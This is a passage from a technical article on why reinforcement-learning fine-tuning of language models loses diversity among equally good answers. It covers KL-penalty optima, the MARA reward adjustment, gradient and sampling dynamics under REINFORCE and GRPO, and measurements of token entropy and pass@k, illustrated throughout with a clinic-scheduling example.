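π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (Λ − r(a)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the clinic, with an even reference and a reward gap of 0.1, this gives 81/19 at β = 0.05, 95/5 at β = 0.01 and 99.5/0.5 at β = 0.001. The forward penalty is much gentler than the reverse one but still ends up with nearly all the probability on Tuesday. If the rewards are equal, both denominators are the same and the reference odds again carry over unchanged.

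A forward KL penalty also doesn't make training equivalent to the forward-KL fitting that the intuition describes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, the gradient of the penalized objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL divergence toward any fixed target. This puts them at odds with *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which presents alternatives to the reverse KL as a neglected remedy for lost diversity. Methods that fit a target distribution directly differ from those that add a forward KL penalty to a reward.

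The formulas were checked on a simulated policy with 100 options. In one test, two good options had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the better one was much less likely under the reference policy. The formula for the reverse KL penalty predicted that the policy would switch to preferring the better option once the penalty weight β fell below about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. In another test, two equally rewarded options started with a fifteenfold difference in probability and kept it.

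The paper's title fits some of these cases better than others. When the penalty is weak and the rewards are unequal, the optimal policy is collapsed. When the rewards tie, the optimal policy keeps whatever imbalance the reference had, so it is balanced if the reference was.

In their experiment with a language model, the policy collapsed more than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either answer equally, as long as the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, every run but one collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favored, and the rest settled on 2. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps 1 more likely than 2, so something in the training process must have caused those runs to settle on 2.

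### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the reference makes most likely, z, as an anchor. Every good answer y then earns

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

while answers below the threshold keep their original reward. A good answer that is rare under the reference earns a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum.

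Suppose the clinic's reference policy gives Tuesday a 90% probability and Thursday 10%, both days have a reward of 1, and β is 0.05. MARA uses Tuesday as the anchor and keeps its reward at 1, but raises Thursday's to 1.11, which makes the optimum 50/50. MARA also removes differences in reward above the threshold. If Thursday's original reward were 0.9 and the threshold 0.85, MARA would still raise Thursday's reward to 1.11.

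The balance depends on the penalty coefficient β, because the adjusted reward on its own favors Thursday. If developers computed the rewards for β = 0.05 but trained with β = 0.01, the optimum would favor Thursday by about 6,600 to 1. At β = 0.1, it would favor Tuesday 75/25. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of complete texts rather than outcomes, so a day with twice as many good wordings would get twice the probability unless the method were adapted to group wordings by day.

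On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many, but not all, MARA runs came close to an even split while still learning the required format. This is the paper's most relevant result for a chosen mixture.

The other experiments measured variety more loosely. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, and counted how many of its ten replies to a creative prompt were meaningfully distinct. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO. With MARA it was 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version is a clear improvement. Forward MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, 1.60 against 1.32. However, diversity measured by the meaning of the replies fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both GRPO and forward MARA, and to 0.186 under reverse MARA.

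For drug discovery, they added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for training models to propose molecules. Each run could evaluate up to 10,000 molecules. The table gives the average number of unique molecules that scored above a threshold. The second task allows only one common type of chemical reaction.

| Task and threshold | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesizable molecules, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 |
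| Synthesizable molecules, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| Restricted reactions, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 |
| Restricted reactions, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |

These gains are small and depend on REINVENT's sigma setting. With a different sigma, MARA found fewer molecules on the restricted task at the lower threshold, 5,353 compared with 5,544. MARA also didn't consistently make the molecules more varied in structure, though it wasn't designed to.

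### What the penalty selects when rewards are binary

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines RLVR with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. Infinitely many policies tie for the highest expected reward, and a KL penalty again selects one of them. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference with invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If the clinic's reference offers Tuesday 45% of the time, Thursday 5% and a closed day 50%, the filtered model offers Tuesday 90% of the time and Thursday 10%.

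The preference for the filtered model holds for every sufficiently small positive β but disappears at β = 0. As β shrinks, it also becomes weak compared with the reward for validity. In one of Dymetman's examples, one policy is 93% valid and close to the filtered model, while another is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β falls below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective.

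This matters when the network can't represent the filtered model. Memorizing one valid output is easier than spreading probability correctly over many, which requires coordinating choices across the whole text. Dymetman argues that a small β therefore pushes a limited model toward a few memorized outputs, and presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

A small experiment illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences (000, 111 and 222), and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone.

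The model's limits explain only the first part of this collapse, down to three sequences. A fully valid policy of this kind can produce at most three sequences, because the middle token must determine the other two tokens. But it can spread its probability over 000, 111 and 222 in the same proportions as the reference. This policy is as valid as one that always produces 000, and its KL divergence from the reference is smaller, so it scores higher on the objective at every positive β. The further collapse to one sequence must come from the path that gradient ascent took.

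Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference with a small β still collapsed, because the early push toward validity led the policy to a nearly deterministic solution first. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem. For the clinic, this path dependence is probably the greater danger, since the policy needs only one token to represent a split between two days.

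### What a strong penalty costs

One reply to these results is that a KL penalty does guarantee variety. If the reference gives every output some probability, so does the optimum, because exp(r/β) is never zero. Juneja and colleagues rely on this to avoid mode collapse in their game between two models.

This is true for any positive β, but it guarantees very little, since odds of 22,000 to 1 also satisfy it. To keep the clinic's split within 60/40 despite a reward gap of 0.1, β has to be about 0.25. A penalty that strong protects wrong answers as well as right ones. With binary rewards, Dymetman gives the share of valid outputs at the optimum as

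μ = A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β)),

where A is the reference's share of valid outputs. For 90% of outputs to be valid, β has to be 0.23 if the reference is valid 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is valid half the time. A single β therefore gives different accuracy on easy and hard prompts.

Suppose the clinic's reference sometimes offers a closed day, which earns 0, and otherwise splits evenly between Tuesday, which earns 1, and Thursday, which earns 0.9. The optimum then trades variety against errors:

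| β | Tuesday/Thursday split | Closed-day offers, if 50% in the reference | Closed-day offers, if 90% in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5/47.5 | 28% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 60/40 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 88/12 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The less accurate the reference model is, the more accuracy is lost by keeping its mixture of answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, where they trained a small transformer to find paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each pair of endpoints. With a penalty, it kept many different paths but made more errors, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

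Their analysis also finds that the guarantee may not hold under gradient training, because an option whose probability has already fallen to zero can stay at zero even though the optimum would give it some weight. Much the same can happen in a softmax policy when an option's probability is too small for it to be sampled.

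## Why does training drop one of two equally good outcomes?

Almost every run in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment settled on a single number, even though both numbers earned the same reward. Expected reward can't explain this, so the explanation has to come from how training moves the logits.

### How one outcome overtakes another

Suppose the clinic's model offers Tuesday 50% of the time, Thursday 30% and a closed day 20%. Tuesday and Thursday each earn a reward of 1, and the closed day earns 0. Suppose also that training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps, called gradient flow, which leaves chance out for now.

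Raising outcome i's logit increases its probability at a rate of p(i)(1 − p(i)) and lowers every other outcome's probability p(k) at a rate of p(i)p(k). Adding up the effects on expected reward gives the speed at which training moves the logit:

dz(i)/dt = p(i) a(i),

where the advantage a(i) is the outcome's reward minus the current average. In a softmax policy, the log of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so

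d/dt log( p(i) / p(j) ) = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j).

Sinha and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1. The factor p(i) appears because the policy generates its own training data, and a common outcome contributes more of it.

At the clinic, the average reward is 0.8, so Tuesday and Thursday both have an advantage of 0.2. Tuesday's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and Thursday's at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The log-ratio between them therefore grows at 0.04 per unit of time, even though the two days are equally good. (One unit of time is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1.)

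For two outcomes that both earn 1 when everything else earns 0, the advantage is the same as the failure probability f, and the equation becomes

d/dt log( p₁ / p₂ ) = f × (p₁ − p₂).

The more common outcome increases its lead over the other because it gets a larger share of the credit for not being a failure. When there are no failures, there is no credit to share, so the ratio between the two outcomes stops changing.

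### Is the collapse exponential and inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the leading outcome's share grows exponentially relative to the others and that collapse is unavoidable, even with equal rewards. They argue that as an outcome's probability grows, its own update gets stronger, which makes the probability grow faster still. But they hold the advantage constant while the probability grows. For tied outcomes, the advantage is f, which training drives toward zero at the same time.

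In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) found a change of variables that makes the long-run behaviour easy to work out. Let v = exp(−z), where z is an outcome's logit. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the difference between their v's never changes. If the clinic's logits start at the logs of the probabilities, v is 2 for Tuesday, 3.33 for Thursday and 5 for the closed day, so Thursday's v stays 1.33 above Tuesday's throughout training.

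The rates of change of the three logits also add up to zero, so the logits have a constant sum and the product of the three v's stays at 33.3. As the closed day's probability goes to zero, its v grows without limit, so the product of the other two must shrink to zero. Thursday's v can't fall below 1.33, so Tuesday's must go to zero. The ratio of Tuesday's probability to Thursday's is Thursday's v divided by Tuesday's, so it grows without limit.

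So collapse is inevitable in this example, but it is far from exponential. Solving the equations gives these times:

| Tuesday/Thursday split, ignoring closed days | Closed-day offers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5/37.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 75/25 | 2.0% | 32 |
| 90/10 | 0.11% | 512 |
| 99/1 | 0.0007% | 68,800 |

In the long run the ratio grows like 0.38 times the square root of time, so going from 99/1 to 999/1 would take about a hundred times as long as reaching 99/1. The closed day's probability falls roughly as 1/(2t). *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a rate of the same order for the shortfall in reward when a single action is best.

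If the clinic's model never offers a closed day, a 90/10 split stays at 90/10. An exactly even split stays even with or without failures, but with failures any small imbalance will grow.

The exponential version requires failures to keep occurring. If closed-day offers stayed at 5%, perhaps because the network couldn't learn to avoid certain errors, the split would reach 99/1 after about 124 units of time instead of 68,800. This may partly explain the result of an experiment by Sinha and colleagues on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. An even spread over the 42 paths would have given 83/17. The bonus may even have contributed to the collapse, because it also keeps the policy producing wrong answers, which widen the gap between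 the probabilities of the tied outcomes.

### What changes when the rewards differ

If Tuesday earns 1, Thursday earns 0.9 and there are no closed days, the log-ratio grows at 0.2 × p(1 − p), where p is Tuesday's probability. Starting from an even split, the policy reaches 99/1 after about 540 units of time. That is much faster than with equal rewards, but the ratio eventually grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially.

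Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under gradient flow every outcome with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its probability. This contradicts another of Sinha and colleagues' conclusions, that the outcome that starts with the largest p(i)a(i) wins. Suppose Tuesday starts at 10%, Thursday at 60% and the closed day at 30%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Thursday's logit initially rises at 0.156 and Tuesday's at 0.036, so Thursday's lead grows at first, but Tuesday eventually wins. Anyone who stopped the run early would probably conclude that Thursday had won.

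A language model can drop a lower-reward behaviour quite quickly. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability, then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that only one of them would answer correctly. With 480 training prompts, that character's share rose to almost 100%. The reward made no reference to the characters' names, so the shift came only from the difference in their accuracy.

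### Natural policy gradient leaves ties alone

The drift between tied outcomes depends on the optimizer as well as the objective. Natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly each logit affects the policy's probabilities, and this cancels the factor p(i). *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the resulting update:

new p(a) ∝ old p(a) × exp(η × advantage of a),

where η is the learning rate. Two outcomes with equal rewards have the same advantage, so the update multiplies both by the same number and their ratio never changes. From 50/30/20, the clinic's model would end at 62.5/37.5/0. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this rule is equivalent to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads according to how much fitter it is than the population average.

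For natural gradient, the log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward. Sinha and colleagues' abstract describes the dynamics this way, although their theorem shows something else. Under that rule, the ratio does grow exponentially when rewards differ, and a gap of 0.1 takes an even split to 99/1 in about 46 units of time. But when rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same, so the abstract's further claim that collapse is "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm" is wrong for tied outcomes.

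Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyze several training methods in this natural-gradient setting. They find that GRPO preserves the ratios between correct answers, while STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, leads to a winner-takes-all collapse. In their derivation for STaR, the log-ratio grows at (p₁ − p₂)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct answer, so it would keep growing even after every answer was correct. Ordinary gradient steps on a softmax policy give a different result. Fine-tuning on correct samples then moves each correct outcome's logit at p(i)/ρ − p(i), so the log-ratio grows at (p₁ − p₂)(1 − ρ)/ρ, which again fades to zero as failures disappear. The prediction for STaR therefore seems to depend on how the training is modelled.

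Neither kind of gradient describes language-model training exactly. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, and the probabilities of a model's outcomes all depend on the same weights.

### Chance can move a tied policy too

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, samples an outcome and multiplies its reward by ∇ log π. The plainest version subtracts no baseline from the reward, so even an outcome of average quality becomes more likely when the policy samples it.

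Suppose the clinic's model is at 90/10, never offers a closed day and always earns 1. Sampling Tuesday raises Tuesday's logit by 0.1η and lowers Thursday's by the same amount, so the log-odds in favor of Tuesday go up by 0.2η. Sampling Thursday moves the log-odds down by 1.8η. Tuesday comes up nine times as often, so the average change is

0.9 × 0.2η − 0.1 × 1.8η = 0.

The same balance holds at every split, but the typical size of a step does not stay the same:

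| Split | Change if Tuesday is sampled | Change if Thursday is sampled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +1.0η | −1.0η | 1.0η |
| 90/10 | +0.2η | −1.8η | 0.6η |
| 99/1 | +0.02η | −1.98η | 0.2η |
| 99.9/0.1 | +0.002η | −1.998η | 0.06η |

Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives a general rule for the size of an update, which depends on the probability of the sampled action and on how concentrated the policy is. When one outcome's probability is close to 1, the policy almost always samples that outcome, and the resulting update barely changes the policy.

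Chance therefore moves the policy quickly near an even split and slowly near the extremes. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 100 updates to move the log-odds by one unit near an even split, and about 2,500 near 99/1. After a long run, the policy will probably be near one extreme, even though the updates don't push it toward either one on average.

But the model won't stay there forever. A sum of bounded steps with zero average either settles at some finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The log-odds can't settle, because the steps don't shrink to zero at any finite value. So the model will eventually switch from Tuesday to Thursday, then back again, and so on, with longer and longer stays at each end. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves a related result that, with probability 1, stochastic gradient training at any constant learning rate doesn't keep sampling a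 single action forever. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a rare answer irreversible, which is too strong for this case, but a training run of normal length could easily end before the rare answer returned.

This differs from neutral drift in population genetics, the usual analogy. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the genetic model to collections of text that are repeatedly resampled. In that model, a token's expected share stays constant, but a token whose share reaches zero cannot return. A token with 10% of the positions has a 10% chance of eventually taking over all of them. A softmax policy never assigns an outcome exactly zero probability, so it can linger near probabilities of 0 and 1 but can still move away from them.

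Natural gradient preserves a tie perfectly when the gradient is exact, but may destroy it permanently when it estimates the gradient from samples. To estimate its update from one sample, the method divides the reward by the sampled outcome's probability. When Tuesday has a 99% probability and Thursday 1%, each sampled Tuesday raises the log-odds of Tuesday by about η, compared with 0.02η for REINFORCE. With a learning rate of 0.1, each of these updates shrinks Thursday's probability by almost 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance that the model never samples Thursday again.

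Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this kind of noise. A baseline of 0.9 makes every step a tenth as large, and a baseline of 1, which matches the reward exactly, stops the updates. Training is therefore less likely to drop one of two tied outcomes when the method predicts the reward accurately.

### GRPO learns only from groups that disagree

GRPO's baseline is the group average, so a group of correct answers causes no update, and random drift of the REINFORCE kind stops once the model is always right. (Updates on other prompts can still shift the mix, because all prompts share the same network.)

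A failed answer starts the log-odds moving again, on average toward the day the model already favors. Suppose one of eight answers offers a closed day. The seven good answers each get an advantage of 0.38, and the bad one gets −2.65. If the model splits its good answers 90/10, the seven will contain 6.3 Tuesdays and 0.7 Thursdays on average. Each good answer raises its own day's logit, so the expected change in the log-odds is 0.26η toward Tuesday, compared with zero under REINFORCE without failures.

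Even a perfectly balanced policy can't stay balanced, because seven good answers never divide evenly between two days. Whichever day gets more of them gains a slight lead, and later groups tend to widen it. Lochab and colleagues saw this in a small simulation. When three correct outputs started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be overrepresented, and the policy collapsed to an arbitrary one of the three.

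They also derive an expected drift in the log-ratio proportional to p₁ − p₂, and conclude that the collapse accelerates as the gap widens. This conclusion holds only if the advantage of a correct answer stays fixed. About 8% of groups of eight contain a wrong answer when 1% of answers are wrong, but only 0.8% do when 0.1% are wrong. The drift per prompt therefore fades as wrong answers become rarer, much as it does under gradient flow.

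GRPO still preserves the mixture somewhat less well than gradient flow, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when failures are rare. Dividing by it makes the drift up to 2.6 times as strong at the same failure rate in groups of eight, and up to 7.9 times as strong in groups of 64.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also predict that GRPO will lose variety, but for a different reason. In their model, GRPO does not favor any correct answer over another, and the noise from small batches makes the policy drift until it settles on one or a few. They model this noise as depending on the batch size and the current probabilities, so it would persist even when every answer is correct, whereas GRPO's group baseline would remove it in that case. Training on a task the model never fails could distinguish the two accounts, because the policy should keep drifting under their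 noise term but not under the group baseline.

### A proof of collapse and its gap

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about averaging the weights of two checkpoints, but it also analyzes collapse in a model with K good outcomes, each with reward 1, and one bad outcome with reward 0. Each outcome has its own logit. Theorem C.1 states that if training uses REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL penalty, and the learning rate is small enough, the policy converges to a single good outcome with probability 1.

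The proof first shows that the bad outcome's probability goes to zero. It then compares the leading outcome with each rival. Let u be the amount by which one update raises the leader's logit relative to the rival's. The update multiplies the rival's odds against the leader by exp(−u). According to Lemma C.6, this factor is below 1 on average, by a definite margin. If that were true, the rivals' odds would go to zero.

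However, the proof of the lemma instead shows that exp(u) averages more than 1, which does not imply that exp(−u) averages less than 1. When u is random, both averages can be above 1. For example, if exp(u) is equally likely to be 2 or 1/2, then exp(u) and exp(−u) both average 1.25.

The lemma is false in the REINFORCE example, so the problem is more than a missing step in the proof. At 90/10, with a learning rate of 0.1 and closed days too rare to matter, u is +0.02 with probability 0.9 and −0.18 with probability 0.1. The average of exp(u) is 1.0017, which agrees with the proof, but the average of exp(−u) is 1.0019, so Thursday's odds against Tuesday rise slightly on average. Failures push the leader ahead, but at any fixed learning rate the noise outweighs that push once failures are rare enough. With the settings above, this happens when the failure rate is below about 2%. A smaller learning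 rate lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it.

Nothing else in the appendix supplies the missing bound. Since the lemma fails for REINFORCE, repairing the theorem would take a different argument, not just a more careful proof of the same inequality.

For GRPO with two good outcomes, a different argument works if we count only the groups that cause an update. There will always be another such group, because the bad outcome's probability never quite reaches zero. In each one, the expected change favors whichever day is ahead. As the lead grows, this push approaches a constant size and the randomness shrinks, so the log-odds must diverge to either plus or minus infinity. But the wait between these groups keeps getting longer, so the ratio again grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of training steps.

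Under REINFORCE, if both outcomes always earn 1, the policy does not converge permanently to one of them, because the log-odds keep swinging. At a late enough moment, though, it will almost certainly be close to one extreme. When there is also a bad outcome, the more likely good outcome gets an extra push that fades over time, and the proof does not settle whether that push makes its lead permanent. Someone who inspects the clinic's model after a fixed number of steps would see much the same thing in either case.

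### Why a KL penalty may not hold the mixture in place

Dang and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty toward the initial policy converges, the good outcomes end with the same relative probabilities they started with (Theorem C.10). They derive this by setting the gradient to zero, and the result is the KL optimum from the previous section. They take it as a reason to start reinforcement learning from a varied policy, since the penalty can't add variety among good outcomes.

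The condition that training converges is a demanding one. With a constant learning rate and no baseline, every rewarded sample moves the logits, so the policy keeps jittering around the optimum. How far it strays depends on the strength of the penalty's pull. With an even reference policy, the penalty changes the log-odds L by

−2ηβ × p(1 − p) × L

per update. At 90/10 this is −0.40ηβ, but at 99/1 it is only −0.09ηβ. The pull back toward the middle gets weaker as the policy gets closer to collapse, for the same reason that the noise does: a softmax policy's probabilities hardly respond to its logits near an extreme.

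When two outcomes always earn 1 and training takes small steps with one sample per update, this pull overcomes the sampling noise and keeps the policy clustered around the even split only if β is more than half the learning rate. If β is a fifth of the learning rate, the policy spends most of its time around 99/1 or 1/99, although the optimum is 50/50. Averaging the update over B samples divides the required β by B.

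This sampling noise could plausibly explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on 2 when the optimum still favored 1. Their model also had to learn the answer format, and failures while it was learning would have increased the lead of whichever number was ahead. By the time the model used the format reliably, its policy may have been so close to an extreme that the penalty could barely move it.

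## How fast do language models lose variety in training?

The calculations so far dealt with two or three outcomes, each with its own logit. In a language model, all outcomes share the same billions of weights, so researchers have to train models and measure how fast variety disappears. Most have tracked token entropy during RLVR, which usually falls early.

### Trading entropy for accuracy

For *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 open base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used GRPO and similar algorithms, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the drop in token entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, both shares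 were above 90%.

We would expect this timing if entropy fell mostly because probability moved away from wrong answers, since that shift slows as wrong answers become rarer. But we can't confirm this from token entropy, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In these runs, a simple formula links validation performance R to token entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. If a were 20 points and b were 65, a model would score 32 at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 42.9 at 0.1 and 45 at zero. A model that had already fallen to 0.1 would have only about two points left to gain.

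The fitted curve predicts well in the setting it was fitted to. Cui and colleagues used the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to forecast the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The curve stayed the same when they switched between three algorithms.

However, any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will fit a smooth curve, even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues also note that studies with other models or with off-policy data (samples from a different policy) found different entropy patterns, so they don't present the relationship as universal.

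Even if the formula held exactly, it would give little reason to remove a deliberate mixture. The clinic's hundred-token reply with one 50/50 choice has an average entropy of only 0.007 nats per token. With a = 20, the formula predicts that keeping that choice would lower the score by about 0.14 points.

### Which training choices drive the fall?

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever token entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and reached 34.0%, while plain GRPO reached at most 31.4%. So a model can improve without giving up entropy, and the trade-off between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues measured is a feature of training without entropy control.

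Several ordinary settings also affect how far entropy falls, including the number of updates per batch and the clipping band. After the first update, the remaining samples in the batch come from a slightly outdated policy, and further updates on them amplify any existing rise or fall in entropy. The clipping band limits how far one batch can usefully move a token's probability, to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

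| Setting | Token entropy after training | Accuracy on one try | Solved within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
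| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Final entropy differs by a factor of more than thirty between these runs, but accuracy on one try differs by no more than about a point. The number of problems solved within 64 tries varies more, and is lowest where entropy is lowest. Raising the upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster when they lead to good results, while reducing the lower limit lets training push their probability further down when they lead to bad ones.

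Smaller training sets also led to lower entropy. With one exception, sets of similar problems led to lower entropy than random sets of the same size. A model trained on 616 problems still performed about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore see little difference between datasets that left the model with different amounts of variety.

Jin and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assigned to their correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses were generally more probable. GRPO made both kinds more probable and narrowed the gap between them, so the models became more confident, but their confidence was a weaker indicator of whether they were right. This miscalibration was worse in runs where entropy fell further.

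Jin and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct short word sequences in the responses. This count had an average correlation of 0.87 with token entropy over four training settings. That is a good reason to expect more repetitive text when entropy falls, but the count only measures wording, and a model could repeat its phrases and still vary its answer.

### When is lower entropy harmless?

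The drop from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, mentioned at the start, occurred in a search agent, a model trained to answer questions by querying a search engine. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that the agent's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards, which left GRPO with almost no learning signal. The run didn't crash and looked healthy even though it had stopped improving. The log gives only the two end points, so we can't tell whether most of this drop also came early.

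*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a one-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. Token entropy dropped from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps and stayed there for the remaining 80, but accuracy continued to improve. One of the two runs had its best score at the last step.

A model's starting entropy seems to matter more than any fixed threshold. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models that had different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples, before GRPO. The entropy of a model fine-tuned for one pass through the examples fell from 0.078 to 0.049 during GRPO. That is lower than the entropy of Verma's stalled agent, but the model's pass@10 still rose from 0.748 to a peak of 0.824. The entropy of a model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes fell from 0.018 to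 0.004. Its pass@10 dropped from 0.527 to 0.176 between steps 50 and 200, and its accuracy on a single try fell from 8.5% to 2%.

Whether a fall in entropy does harm depends on which outputs lose probability. Suppose the clinic's model offers Tuesday and Thursday 40% of the time each and a closed day 20% of the time. Its outcome entropy is 1.52 bits. If training removes only the closed day, entropy falls to 1 bit, but Tuesday and Thursday remain equally likely. Lower entropy is also harmless when the model settles on one layout or one of several equivalent phrasings. For a question with a single correct answer, low outcome entropy is the goal, as long as the model settles on that answer.

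A loss of variety can even accompany better performance. Jin and colleagues trained only on math problems, but single-try coding scores were higher when entropy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.89.

The usual curve of token entropy doesn't show whether a loss of variety is harmful. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) shows this in simulations that separate the formatting of a solution from its content. In one, token entropy fell by 46% although only the formatting had become more uniform. In another, the content lost 79% of its entropy while token entropy rose by 9%. Because these cases were constructed, they show that the curve can be misleading, but not how often it is in real training.

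### Why base models catch up over many tries

Pass@k measures answers, so it avoids some of these problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with hundreds of tries mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 56%.

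Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better than their base models with one or a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. With 128 tries on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

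A base model may reach the right number by luck if it guesses often enough, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of its 25. The same crossover appeared in coding, where tests are much harder to pass by guessing.

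Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could, and that it gave the trained model's solutions fairly high probability. They concluded that current RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones.

Lower token entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature flattens a distribution without changing which option is most likely. At the clinic, doubling the temperature would turn a 99/1 split into about 91/9, and no finite temperature would make the split even.

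A weak KL penalty did not help either. With β = 0.001, accuracy on one try was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

Pass@k is poorly suited to measuring whether a model keeps a deliberate mixture of answers, because it counts problems with at least one correct answer among k samples. If either open day is acceptable, a clinic model that always offers Tuesday has a perfect pass@k for every k. The dispute over pass@k is about losing rare correct answers to hard problems, which is related to but different from losing one of two equally good outcomes.

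### Does RLVR only narrow what a model can do?

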